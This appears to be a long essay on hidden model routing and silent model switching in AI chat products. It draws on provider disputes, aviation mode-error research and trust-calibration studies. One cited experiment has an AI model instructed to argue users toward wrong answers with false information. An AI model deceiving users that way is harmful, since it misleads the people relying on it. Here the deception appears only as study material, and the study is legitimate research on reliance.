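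OpenAI then removed the router for free users and subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. Storyboard18's *ChatGPT free users shifted to GPT-5.2 Instant* (2025) dates the change to a release note of December 11. The new default was the fastest and cheapest model in the series, and users had to select reasoning manually. OpenAI said that the change gave users more control and that users preferred the standard chat experience. The change also saved money, which is compatible with OpenAI's explanation. In Mahmood's game, the user and the provider can both prefer the standard model if it is the only one worth the wait, as may be the case for many quick questions.

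Users' suspicions have often gone further than the evidence. In August 2025, some users believed that OpenAI was steering costly requests to cheaper models, The Decoder reported. OpenAI had sharply cut paying customers' reasoning quotas when it launched GPT-5, and it raised them after the criticism. But Altman said in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that the automatic switcher had also broken for much of a day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who noticed worse answers were right, but they couldn't tell whether a fault or a deliberate policy was the cause.

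The same problem arose with Claude. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) described widespread speculation that Anthropic had reduced Claude's effort because it was short of computing power. Recent outages and tighter limits at peak hours made this plausible. The revenue chief of OpenAI, a competitor, also claimed in an internal memo that Anthropic had failed to secure enough capacity. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to cope with demand.

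The weakest accusations rely on asking a model what it is. In the forum thread *[Bug] Paying $250/month for Ultra*, a Google subscriber who had selected Claude Opus 4.6 got a reply that named the model as Sonnet, and concluded that Sonnet was answering. Another user replied that models may not know their own versions.

A dispute in August 2026 had better evidence of substitution, but no direct evidence that OpenAI was trying to save on computing. In the OpenAI forum thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a subscriber posted a browser network log showing that a request for GPT-5.6 Pro had gone to GPT-5.5 mini. Others reported similar downgrades without a notice. OpenAI acknowledged in the thread that it may temporarily limit access to models "based on account activity", even on paid plans, but declined to describe the checks. One user in *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*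 eventually saw a warning about suspicious activity. Checks for shared or compromised accounts could explain that case. The dispute also shows that choosing a model manually protects users only if the provider honours the choice.

### Whether lost subscribers discipline providers

The usual reply to these worries is that a provider that gives people poor answers will lose them to a competitor. Some evidence supports this. OpenAI added manual modes within days of the GPT-5 backlash, and Anthropic restored Claude Code's higher default after five weeks of complaints. Many customers had switched from ChatGPT to Claude earlier in 2026, as Nolan reported, and the backlash over Claude Code threatened that growth as Anthropic prepared to go public.

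In Mahmood's game, the threat of losing users deters throttling once P is high enough, because throttling then no longer benefits the provider. The threat has no effect in the V = 1 example, however large P is, because the patient user never leaves.

That result holds only if the user has no other provider. Suppose a rival sends the same task straight to its own reasoning model, and switching is free. The user would then do better to switch for 0.75 than to retry the standard model for 0.5. If losing the user would cost the provider more than 0.5, its cheapest response is to escalate after the first failure. The user would then get 0.7, which closes four-fifths of the original gap. But this works only if the user knows what each company will do after a failure, and hidden routing keeps users from knowing this.

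Competition also pushes providers hardest to fix the problems users can notice. The reported fall in ChatGPT's daily use came from slow answers, and the remedy was faster, cheaper ones. Wrong answers create less of this pressure when users believe them, because those users have no reason to cancel.

Even when users notice failures, leaving at once may not help them. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (2026) considers a provider that secretly chooses between an expensive model and a cheap one for each task, while the client can end the arrangement at any time. Under some pay-for-performance contracts, a client who quits at the first failure always owes nothing at that point. A provider that expects this has no reason to pay for the expensive model, so it uses the cheap one from the start.

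## What silent switches do to users' mental models

People who regularly use an AI assistant learn what it does well, where it tends to fail and how to word a request. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 graduate students at an American university for *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, and all but one used such tools. One student asked for a recipe using only the food in the kitchen, and three times in a row the model added ingredients that weren't there. The student started writing much more exact prompts and kept the habit. Another stopped using language models to find research papers because so many of the results were fake.

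Users learn these things from whichever model is answering, but they remember them as facts about the product. If one product name covers several models, a precaution learned with one may be unnecessary with another, and a strength seen in the best model may be missing after a fallback. Wording that works with one model may also work less well with another. Software teams already treat their instructions to a model as specific to that model, which was part of Perez's case against routers.

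### Learning where a system fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of learning with an online game. Paid workers saw a series of shapes, and an AI called Marvin labelled each one as defective or not. A worker who accepted Marvin's label earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead press a button that always gave the correct label but paid nothing. The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to judge the shapes unaided. To make money, workers had to learn when Marvin failed.

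In one session, Marvin failed on small circles. The worker first noticed the failures on small red circles, was then surprised by failures on small blue ones, and made most of the session's mistakes before round 45. After that, the worker understood that colour didn't matter.

Workers did much worse when Marvin's errors were not confined to one kind of shape. In one version, Marvin failed on 85% of a certain kind of shape and also on 15% of everything else. Accepting its label on the other shapes still earned an average of 1 cent (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), yet the share of workers who chose correctly stayed near 50% and barely rose with practice. When Marvin failed only on the one kind of shape, workers improved over time, even if it got some of those shapes right.

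Hidden switching can make simple error patterns more complicated. Suppose one model is poor at long sums and another at comparing contract clauses. Someone who always got the first model would soon learn to check the sums. If a router alternates between the two without notice, sums go wrong on some days and clause comparisons on others, and each failure looks random. The user could learn the longer rule of checking both, but workers in the game also scored lower when Marvin had two separate weaknesses instead of one.

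### Mode errors in the cockpit

Aviation researchers studied a similar problem in the early 1990s, when computers had taken over much of the flying. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* treats a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine. Such an error requires both a user who has lost track of the system's state and a system that responds differently to the same input depending on that state.

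Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, tested 20 airline pilots on the flight management system of the Boeing 737-300, which can follow a programmed route and control the aircraft's height and speed. Fourteen had considerable experience on the aircraft, and six were finishing their training on it. Each flew an hour-long simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco with an instructor in the other seat. Sarter and Woods built events into the flight to reveal what the pilot believed the automation was doing, and asked questions during quiet stretches.

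Fewer than six of the pilots had any trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route or setting up a holding pattern, but they had more trouble with unusual events. Sarter and Woods asked how they would abandon a takeoff at 40 knots, and 16 of the 20 described pulling back the throttles, reversing thrust and braking. But below 64 knots the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, pushes the throttles forward again unless the pilot disconnects it. Only four pilots disconnected it at once, and one of them did so because it seemed to be standard procedure, without knowing why it mattered.

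Some of the questions concerned mode changes that the pilot doesn't command. In one climbing mode, for example, the pilot sets the rate of climb, but the system switches to another mode if that rate is too high to keep a safe speed. Eleven of the 20 pilots, including all six trainees, couldn't say that this would happen. Only five knew that the go-around mode, which is for breaking off a landing, becomes available when the aircraft descends below 2,000 feet with the autothrottle armed.

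The pilots also seemed unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. "I never knew that I did not know this," one said afterwards. Sarter and Woods suggest that pilots stick to a few familiar methods and rarely meet the situations that would expose a mistaken belief. When one does arise, poor feedback about the automation's state makes it hard to learn from. This part of the argument applies easily to chat products, where a user who never finds out which model gave a bad answer can't correct a wrong belief about either model.

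Sarter and Woods extended the idea in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode* (1995). Researchers had first described mode errors in simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user did something, so users had to act to make an error. A flight management system can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a target height, or to keep the pilot from endangering it. This makes *errors of omission* possible, in which the user fails to intervene when needed. The subscriber who keeps pasting in lease clauses after a quota fallback makes this kind of error.

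A mode can also change as a side effect of something else the user does. Sarter and Woods cite a 1990 crash at Bangalore. They believe the pilot selected a lower altitude without realising that the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also started a descent with the engines at idle. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact.

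### Asiana 214

A side effect of this sort contributed to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on July 6, 2013, which killed three passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air accidents in the United States, described the sequence of events in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014).

The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach in clear weather. To descend faster, the pilot selected a mode called flight level change. The aircraft was below the altitude set in the autopilot, so the system started a climb instead. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the autothrottle into a mode called HOLD, in which it doesn't control airspeed. The pilot lowered the nose and continued the approach, and none of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change to HOLD.

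At 500 feet the aircraft was flying at 137 knots, the correct speed for landing, but it was still slowing and the engines were at idle. The crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors* slides, the instructor called out the speed and added power at 90 feet, when the aircraft was down to 110 knots. It could no longer climb away and struck the seawall in front of the runway.

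The Asiana pilot told investigators he thought the automatic throttle was controlling the speed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NTSB hearing on Asiana crash focuses on pilot skill, training* (2013). The NTSB concluded that a "faulty mental model" of the automation led him to turn off speed control by accident. FlightGlobal reported that when investigators asked the head of training at another large 777 operator whether crews generally knew the autothrottle would not "wake up" in this situation, the trainer answered, "I don't think it was widely known at all."

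The crew also nearly undid the mistake without knowing it. The autothrottle would have gone back to holding 137 knots if both pilots' flight director switches, which control guidance on the displays, had been off at the same time, but the crew turned off only one. The 777's manuals didn't mention this reset.

Investigators and the airline disagreed over how much of this was the crew's fault. Asiana argued that the autothrottle should have kept a safe speed anyway, according to a BBC account quoted in WGBH's *NTSB* (2014). The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* lists the crew's handling of the descent, poor monitoring of airspeed and late decision to abandon the landing among the probable causes. It also says that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training inadequately described a complicated system, which made a mode error more likely. Tiredness probably played a part too. The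 mistaken belief was one cause among several, though the others might have mattered less if the autothrottle had done what the pilot expected.

### How far the comparison goes

The closest parallel to chat products is the moment at 500 feet. The pilots saw the reading they wanted on the dial, so they had no reason to question what they believed the automation was doing. A good answer from a weaker model has the same effect. The subscriber gets a sound reply to an easy question, assumes that Thinking is still on, and submits the whole lease.

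But cockpit automation differs greatly from model routing. It has far fewer modes than a router has ways to treat a request. The modes follow fixed rules, and the cockpit displays them, although pilots may not notice. OpenAI kept retraining GPT-5's router, so no ChatGPT user could have predicted its behavior the way a pilot who knew the 777 perfectly could have predicted HOLD. Airlines also train and test their pilots on the automation, while most people learn a chatbot by using it.

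A cockpit mode can change what an action does, so that the same selection starts a climb or a descent, whereas a change of model mostly changes how good the answer is likely to be. The user's mode error is then usually in the decisions around the answer, such as how much detail to put in the prompt, how large a task to hand over, or whether to check the result. Users also usually have more time to catch a mistake. The Asiana crew had seconds to recover, but someone deciding about a lease can take a day. The error rates among the pilots Sarter and Woods studied therefore can't predict those of chatbot users. But the experiments do make it hard to argue that experience and training alone keep a person's mental model accurate when the automation changes state by itself.

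Turkish Airlines flight 1951, which crashed near Amsterdam in 2009, is a closer match to a hidden switch. The aircraft's left height sensor was faulty, and it fed the autothrottle even when the crew had selected the other flight computer. No pilot training or documentation for the 737 covered this. Dekker (2023), in *Human Factors Report*, explains that training and manuals could have led the crew to think the fault didn't matter as long as they had selected the other computer. Studying harder wouldn't have helped them, just as it wouldn't help a user whose provider keeps its routing rules private.

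### When a better model makes the team worse

Even a switch to a stronger model can hurt people who have learned to work with the old one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, the doctor has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, so the doctor's decisions about those patients may get worse.

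To measure the risk, Bansal and colleagues define a *compatibility score*. Of the cases the old model got right, it is the share that the new model also gets right:

compatibility = cases both models get right ÷ cases the old model gets right

Suppose the old model gets 80 out of 100 cases right, and the new one gets 90 right but fails on 8 of the 80 that the old model got right.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
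|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old model wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Compatibility is 72 ÷ 80 = 0.9. A user who knew the old model perfectly would accept its answers on the 80 cases it got right and work out the other 20 by hand, so no errors would get through. If the new model replaces it without notice and the user carries on as before, 8 errors get through, all on cases where the user had learned to trust the model. The user gains nothing from the 18 new successes, because they still do those cases by hand.

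With the payoffs used in the Marvin game, this user's earnings would drop from 320 cents to 160. Someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would go from 0 to 200. An incompatible improvement can therefore hurt the users who understood the old model best while helping those who never tried to understand it. This is compatible with the argument that automatic routing helps people who never touch the menu, since that argument concerns the second group.

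Bansal and colleagues tested the effect in the same game. Workers played 150 rounds, starting with a version of Marvin that was 80% accurate and learning when it made mistakes. At round 75, its accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the new version made mistakes only in situations where the old one had also made them, and their scores improved. For others, it made mistakes in new situations, and they scored lower than workers whose Marvin stayed at 80%. Scores dipped after the update, then stabilized as workers learned the new pattern of mistakes.

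This is good evidence that a more accurate model is not always more useful, but adjusting to a new model may be harder in real life than it was in the game. Workers found out after every round whether Marvin had been right. Someone who asks a chatbot about a lease may never find out, so the old belief could last much longer. The game's model also changed only once, whereas a router may bring back the old model an hour later, just as the user is getting used to the new one.

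In the same example, compatibility is lower after a fallback from the stronger model to the weaker, at 72 ÷ 90 = 0.8. The user now meets errors in 18 cases that used to be safe. If a router picks between the two models at random, only 72 cases are always safe, fewer than with either model alone. A router that always picked a model able to answer correctly, when there was one, would get 98 right, and the user would hardly need to know which model had answered. Whether hidden switching damages a mental model therefore depends a good deal on how well the router chooses. The routers that Li and colleagues tested were well short of perfect, especially on questions that few models could answer.

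Developers can train a new model to be compatible with the old one. Bansal and colleagues added a training penalty for each case that the old model got right and the new one got wrong. They tested this on simple models that predicted reoffending, credit defaults and deaths in hospital, trained on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Without the penalty, compatibility was often poor. In one of the hospital tests, the retrained model was better overall but kept only 40% of the old model's correct predictions. With the penalty, compatibility rose at first with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it very high made the model noticeably less accurate.

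These were small classifiers, so their scores are weak evidence of how today's language models compare. The remedy also depends on one developer controlling both versions. GitHub Copilot's Auto can choose between models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company has an obvious reason to train its model to fail on the same inputs as a competitor's.

### Claude Code's lower default

Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium for about five weeks in the spring of 2026, but the model's name didn't change. Programmers who had learned at high effort what they could safely hand over then got less thinking for the same request to the same named model, unless they raised the setting.

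A dialog announced the change, so it wasn't strictly a hidden switch. But people may dismiss a dialog and keep thinking of the tool by its name. Most users stayed on medium, but that doesn't show how many chose it deliberately.

The spring's complaints can't prove that the lower effort broke people's expectations, because Anthropic's other two changes, the bug and the instruction to write briefly, fell in the same weeks. Any of the three might have disrupted a programmer's usual way of working, and each called for a different response. Raising the effort setting, for instance, would not have fixed the bug.

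The episode does show that a model's name alone doesn't tell users enough to form an accurate mental model. Users had to guess why the tool had got worse, and a wrong guess could easily lead them to abandon tasks that the model still did well at high effort.

### Whether users have a stable picture to lose

Interviews by Viana and colleagues appear to contradict the assumption behind all of this, that users have a fairly settled idea of what the assistant can do. They found that participants "did not maintain stable mental models" and often held several views of the same tool in one conversation. One student described the model as a mathematical framework that nobody should trust, but also thanked it and felt bad about being rude to it. Coders found this switching of views in 20 of the 36 interviews. Viana and colleagues think the switching helps people keep using a tool that repeatedly disappoints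 them. If users' ideas are this fluid, a silent change of model may do little to disrupt them.

However, the students were switching between seeing the model as a machine and seeing it as something like a person, which is a separate matter from judging what it gets right. Someone can say "please" to a chatbot and still know that it invents references. The same students had quite definite ideas about how to use the tools. Thirty-five set limits on what they would use them for, and 22 had stopped using the tools for particular tasks after bad experiences. Thirty-three justified their use by keeping the tools to certain kinds of work, often tedious jobs where a mistake would do little harm. One used them to make plots, for instance. Rules like these depend on the tool continuing to fail in roughly the same places.

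The objection is stronger for checking. Thirty-one of the students verified answers against other sources, and a person who checks everything loses less when the model changes. But checking takes time, and much of the value of knowing a tool well is knowing which answers don't need to be checked.

The students' practical ideas also changed. Viana and colleagues describe a cycle in which each new kind of failure makes people rethink what they use the tool for, and they attribute this partly to the models' frequent changes. Thirty-three of the students used ChatGPT, and the interviews ran from May to September 2025, a period that included the release of GPT-5 and its router. Unannounced product changes may therefore have caused some of the instability in users' mental models. If so, that instability is a poor reason to think such changes do no harm.

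## Trust and error checking when reliability changes unseen

The subscriber with the lease might reread both clauses after the assistant says whether they conflict, but send an email it translated without checking it. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the assistant is wrong, and a hidden switch can change the error rate without changing anything the subscriber sees on the screen.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

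The standard account of when trust in a machine is appropriate is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), which reviews research on trust between people and trust in machines. It treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Trust guides reliance, but so do time and effort. For example, a person short of time may use an answer they doubt.

Too much trust in automation leads to misuse, and too little leads to disuse. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

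Lee and See judge trust by its resolution and specificity as well as its calibration. *Resolution* is how finely trust separates levels of capability. If a system's reliability drops from 95% to 80% and the user's trust hardly moves, resolution is poor. *Specificity* is whether the user trusts the right part of the system at the right time. A user with high functional specificity trusts one mode more than another, and a user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust from moment to moment instead of following the system's long-run record.

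A hidden switch can leave calibration intact while making resolution and specificity almost impossible. Suppose a product answers from two models, one more accurate than the other, and is right about nine times in ten overall. A user who expects that accuracy is well calibrated to the product but misjudges how likely each answer is to be right, because neither model has that accuracy.

Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can rest on: how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers built it to do. Users of a hidden router have little information besides performance, and the performance they have seen comes from several models. Lee and See note that trust with only one basis can be volatile. That may be part of why some users reacted so strongly when they discovered a switch that had probably harmed them little.

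### What it costs to know only the average

Suppose a strong model answers 70% of requests and is right 95% of the time, while a weak model answers the other 30% and is right 80% of the time. Checking an answer takes the user 1 unit of effort and catches any error. An uncaught error does harm equivalent to 8 units of effort. Checking is therefore worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 1 ÷ 8, or 12.5%.

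On average, 9.5 of every 100 answers the product gives are wrong, 3.5 from the strong model and 6 from the weak one. A user who can't see which model answered therefore faces a 9.5% chance of error on every answer. That is below the 12.5% threshold at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the user's best policy is never to check.

| What the user sees and does | Checks | Errors missed | Loss per 100 answers |
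|---|---|---|---|
| No labels, checks nothing | 0 | 9.5 | 76 |
| No labels, checks 30 answers at random | 30 | 6.65 | 83.2 |
| No labels, checks everything | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Labels, checks only the weak model's answers | 30 | 3.5 | 58 |
| Strong model for everything, checks nothing | 0 | 5 | 40, before its extra price |

The label saves the user 18 units per 100 answers by showing which 30 to check. Checking 30 at random leaves the user worse off than checking none.

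Never checking is the best this user can do when they know only the average reliability, though an observer might call it complacent. A training course that made people warier of AI would raise their losses without giving them the information they lack.

Using the strong model for everything saves another 18 units compared with labelled routing, so it is worth paying up to 0.6 units more for each of the 30 requests it takes over. Compared with unlabelled routing, it saves 36 units, so it is worth paying up to 1.2 units more for each. In this example, hiding the switch doubles the extra price a user should be willing to pay to avoid the router.

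Hidden switching can also make people trust a good model too little. If the weak model answers 60% of requests, the average error rate rises to 14%, and a user without labels should check every answer, for a total loss of 100 units. With labels, the user checks only the weak model's 60 answers, and the total loss falls to 76 units. Labels reduce the loss most, by 30 units, when each model answers half the requests.

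### When the label is worth nothing

The example assumes that the weak model is less reliable on the requests it receives, which a good router tries to prevent. If the router sends the weak model only requests that both models would get right 95% of the time, the service costs less to run and the user loses 40 units with or without labels, so the label is worth nothing.

The router doesn't have to be that good for this to happen. Suppose the weak model is right on 88% of what it receives. Its answers are still noticeably worse, but its 12% error rate is just under the threshold for checking, so even a user who sees labels leaves them unchecked. The loss is 56.8 units with or without labels.

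At the original error rates of 5% and 20%, the label changes which answers a user should check only if a missed error is 5 to 20 times as bad as the effort of checking. Below that range, as with a dinner recipe, no answer is worth checking, and above it, as perhaps with a lease that someone is about to sign, every answer is. After seeing the label, the signer might still decide to ask the strong model instead.

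A model's name can mislead users about which answers to check. A router that works by difficulty sends the hardest requests to the strong model, which may then have the higher error rate. Suppose the strong model is right on 85% of its 70 hard requests and the weak model is right on 98% of its 30 easy ones. A user who checks only the weak model's answers, because its name suggests a less capable model, loses 114 units, compared with 88.8 for checking nothing and 74.8 for checking only the strong model's answers. To use a name well, people need to know how reliable the model is on the kind of request it has just answered, and few products provide this information.

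Whether a real product resembles the original example or the reversed one depends partly on what triggers the switch. A quota fallback sends the user's next requests to the weak model whether they are easy or hard, which is close to the original example. A difficulty router is closer to the reversed one, at least when it estimates difficulty well. Li and colleagues' results suggest that routers estimate difficulty only roughly, so many hard requests probably still reach weak models.

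### People who checked better when reliability varied

A well-known experiment on complacency found that people monitored a system better when its reliability kept changing. This contradicts the simple worry that hidden switching makes people monitor a system worse by changing its reliability.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with a desktop flight simulation. An earlier technical report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), gives the details for 24 adults. Participants did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at a set level, and supervised a computer that monitored four temperature and pressure gauges. When a pointer moved away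 from its normal position, the computer usually corrected it. When the computer failed to, the person had ten seconds to notice and press the right key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For some people, the computer caught 14 of them (87.5%) in every block. For others, it caught 9 (56.25%) in every block. For the rest, it alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. Everyone completed twelve blocks over four sessions. The experimenters told people to concentrate on the tracking and fuel tasks, but warned them that the computer was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

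The people whose automation alternated in reliability did not catch significantly more of its failures than the others in the first block, but they did in all eleven later blocks. Their detection rate exceeded 80% after the fourth block, while the rate for people with constant reliability stayed low. When the experimenters turned the automation off for the last two blocks, the constant-reliability group improved but never caught up. The groups responded equally fast and did equally well on the other tasks, so watching the gauges better did not make people slower or worse at their other work.

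Lee and See describe a related 1993 study that shows how poor monitoring can be when reliability is constant. People who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53.4% of the failures, while people who scored low caught only 18.7%. Evidently, a general willingness to trust machines is different from neglecting to check them.

When reliability was constant, people whose computer missed seven faults in every block were not significantly more watchful than people whose computer missed two. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the overall result from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people who repeatedly meet something in the same form settle early on a view of it and stop re-examining that view. Alternating reliability presumably kept people from settling on a view of the computer.

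Parasuraman and colleagues describe instructions that mentioned imperfect automation but no schedule of changes, so the alternation was much like a hidden switch. People coped with it well, which is good evidence against the claim that variation in itself harms checking.

### What the gauges showed that a chat window doesn't

The participants could see every failure, because the pointer sat in the wrong place while a green "OK" light stayed on. Noticing this took attention but no expertise. When a participant pressed the correct key, the pointer jumped back to the centre and stayed there for a moment, which confirmed that the automation had missed a fault. A chatbot's wrong reading of a lease looks just like a right one, and the chatbot offers no similar confirmation when a user catches the error.

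Failures were also frequent enough that a period of low reliability soon became obvious to anyone watching. Even the better automation missed two faults every ten minutes, and the worse one missed seven. In the worked example, by contrast, the strong model makes one error in 20 answers and the weak one makes one in five. A person who asks ten questions a day would get about one error a day on average, and would first have to recognise it as an error.

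More checking isn't always better either. Glancing at a gauge takes a second, so looking more often did the people in the simulation little harm. But in the worked example, a user who checks everything because variation has made them wary loses 100 units instead of 76. The extra checks help only when they are on the weak model's answers, and the user can't target those answers without knowing which they are.

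But when monitoring the gauges was their only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, likewise found that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Someone who sits down to read one chatbot answer about a lease is therefore in a fairly good position to check it, if they understand leases. A programmer who answers email while a coding tool works in another window is much more like the people in the simulation who had other tasks to do.

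### Learning a chatbot's reliability without feedback

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* by Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) examines how much the missing feedback matters. In the first of four experiments, 123 undergraduates answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant that ran on GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, the students saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the assistant always argued against the student's original answer, whether that answer was right or wrong.

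When students had this feedback, the assistant's track record affected how often they adopted its answers. Between the first and fourth conversations, the share who adopted the assistant's answer when it disagreed with them rose from 80% to 95% in the group whose assistant was always right, and fell from 56% to 35% in the group whose assistant was always wrong.

Jones and colleagues report that people followed reliable assistants more often than unreliable ones only when the experimenters showed them the correct answers. With this feedback, people followed reliable assistants, which had always been right, 67% of the time and unreliable ones, which had always been wrong, 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the reliable assistants 38% of the time and the unreliable ones 48% of the time, so the unreliable assistants were at least as persuasive.

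In Lee and See's terms, the students' trust had no resolution. If people can't tell an assistant that is always right from one that is always wrong, they are unlikely to tell apart models that are right 95% and 80% of the time. But the experiment probably overstates the problem for everyday use, because the experimenters told the assistant to persuade, with false information if necessary, and chose questions on which students did about as well as by guessing. Some everyday users also get feedback that these students did not, such as a programmer who can run the code or a cook who can taste the soup.

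People also placed high trust in the assistants in the early conversations, and lost trust only when they saw evidence of errors. If a weak model took over in the middle of a chat, people would presumably give it the same initial trust, plus any further trust the strong model had earned.

Feedback did not always reduce reliance. After the assistant gave four wrong answers in a row, 61% of students still sided with it on the fifth question, which they had felt unsure about. Yet in a survey afterwards, this group rated the assistant as wrong much more often than the other groups did. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) argues that researchers should separate such cases, in which beliefs change but reliance doesn't, from cases in which beliefs change too little or not at all. The distinction affects the choice of remedy, because showing a model's name may correct what users believe about an answer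 without changing how often they check.

### How long it takes to notice a decline

Even people who can see errors need many of them before they conclude that a system has got worse. The closest test of an unannounced decline is *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* by Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026). Sixty people each completed 12 scenarios in which they inspected phone screens for scratches with help from an automated aid. In a training phase, usually of 60 screens, they learned how reliable the aid was, either 75% or 90%. Over the next 100 screens, its reliability stayed the same or fell by 5 or 10 percentage points. People checked the aid's individual verdicts and pressed a button marked "Failure" once they thought it had got worse.

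In the fitted results, suspicion builds slowly. When an aid that had been 90% reliable fell by 10 points, a typical participant had about a 14% chance of having reported the drop after 20 screens, 53% after 40 and 94% after 100. A fall of 5 points was harder to notice, with a 55% chance of a report after 100 screens. People also differed widely, and for the 5-point fall the chance was 16% for someone one standard deviation slower to report than the typical participant and 89% for someone one standard deviation quicker.

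Later in the task, people who had started with the less reliable aid reported a decline after a smaller drop in reliability, but they also raised more false alarms. By the end, the estimated chance that they had reported a decline when nothing had changed was 31%, compared with 9% for people whose aid started at 90%. Tan and colleagues suggest that a good early record leads people to dismiss the first errors as chance, which seems reasonable, since most single errors are. It also means that a company could replace the models people trust most with the least risk of anyone noticing.

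In the worked example, a user who moves from the strong model alone to the router loses 4.5 points of average reliability. Tan and colleagues estimate that, for the aid that started at 90%, reliability must fall by 4.6 points for half of people to report a decline within 100 trials. The user would therefore have roughly an even chance of noticing after checking 100 answers in a row. Those checks would use 100 units, more than the 76 lost by never checking.

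Chatbot users would probably do worse than Tan's participants, who knew that a decline was possible and whose task was to watch for it. Those participants also faced one lasting change, whereas a router switches back and forth. People who aren't watching for a change may not adjust at all. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept trusting an AI system after an update had lowered its performance.

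### Noticing that a different model is answering

People might notice a switch through a drop in accuracy, a change in tone, or an answer that contradicts an earlier one. No known experiment has silently swapped the model behind a chat and measured whether people noticed or checked its answers differently. Tan and colleagues changed the reliability of an inspection aid, and Jones and colleagues used the same model throughout each conversation. Any claim about how silent switching affects trust and checking is therefore an inference from related evidence.

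Inconsistent answers are a plausible clue that reliability has changed. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a study in which people thought aloud while using ChatGPT. One participant trusted it less because it didn't answer simple questions consistently. A switch between models could produce similar inconsistencies, and the user might then start checking answers, even while blaming the product as a whole rather than the switch.

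A substitute model usually reads the conversation so far and tends to continue in the same manner. *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a second model received the first model's earlier replies. The second model's replies became more like the first's, especially at the beginning. The effect on a new, unrelated task was weak for most of the substitutes. If readers go by style, a switch would be hardest to notice when they continue the same piece of work, which is also when they are most likely to assume that nothing has changed. However, the experiments measured the text, not whether people could tell the difference.

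A model can also pick up habits that affect quality from the model it replaces. *New Model, Old Habits* (2026) studied AI agents that change models between sessions of a long task. When the larger model Qwen3.5-27B inherited the history of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B, it checked its work less, almost as little as the small model did. Weak models that inherited a strong model's history generally performed better than they did with their own. Behaviour shifted less in web searches, where documents filled much of the history.

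This complicates the worked example, which gives each model a fixed reliability. If a strong model takes over from a weak one and imitates its careless answers, it may be right less than 95% of the time, and a label with the strong model's name would encourage too much trust. After a quota fallback, the weak model could instead do better than its name suggests, at least for a while. A record of which models gave the earlier answers might therefore be useful alongside the name on the current one.

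### Model names and visible thinking as reasons to trust

The saving of 18 units also depends on people drawing the right conclusion from a model's name, and there is little evidence on whether they do. In *Human-AI Interaction* (2026), 24 students on a digital circuits course compared answers from Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, choosing which pair to compare based on factors such as familiarity and past experience. The students knew which model had written each answer because the researchers wanted brand recognition to have its usual effect. But no group rated the same answers without the names, so the study can't show how much the names changed anyone's judgement.

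Researchers know more about visible reasoning. ChatGPT and similar products often show a summary of the model's thinking, and a user might reasonably treat a long one as a sign of a stronger model or greater effort. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested the effect of such displays on 752 people who screened job applicants with an AI's help. One group saw only the words "AI is thinking", another saw a brief line of reasoning, and a third saw an extensive version. In the second half of the task, people also had a score for the applicant's personality, which was the most important factor in the correct decision. The experimenters told them that the AI didn't have this score.

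In that second half, people who saw no reasoning agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time. Agreement rose to 81.3% with brief reasoning and 81.7% with extensive reasoning. Seeing the AI's reasoning also made people somewhat less willing to act on the personality score, which the AI didn't have. Accuracy improved in every group once people had the score, but by 18.2 points without reasoning and only 15.0 points with extensive reasoning.

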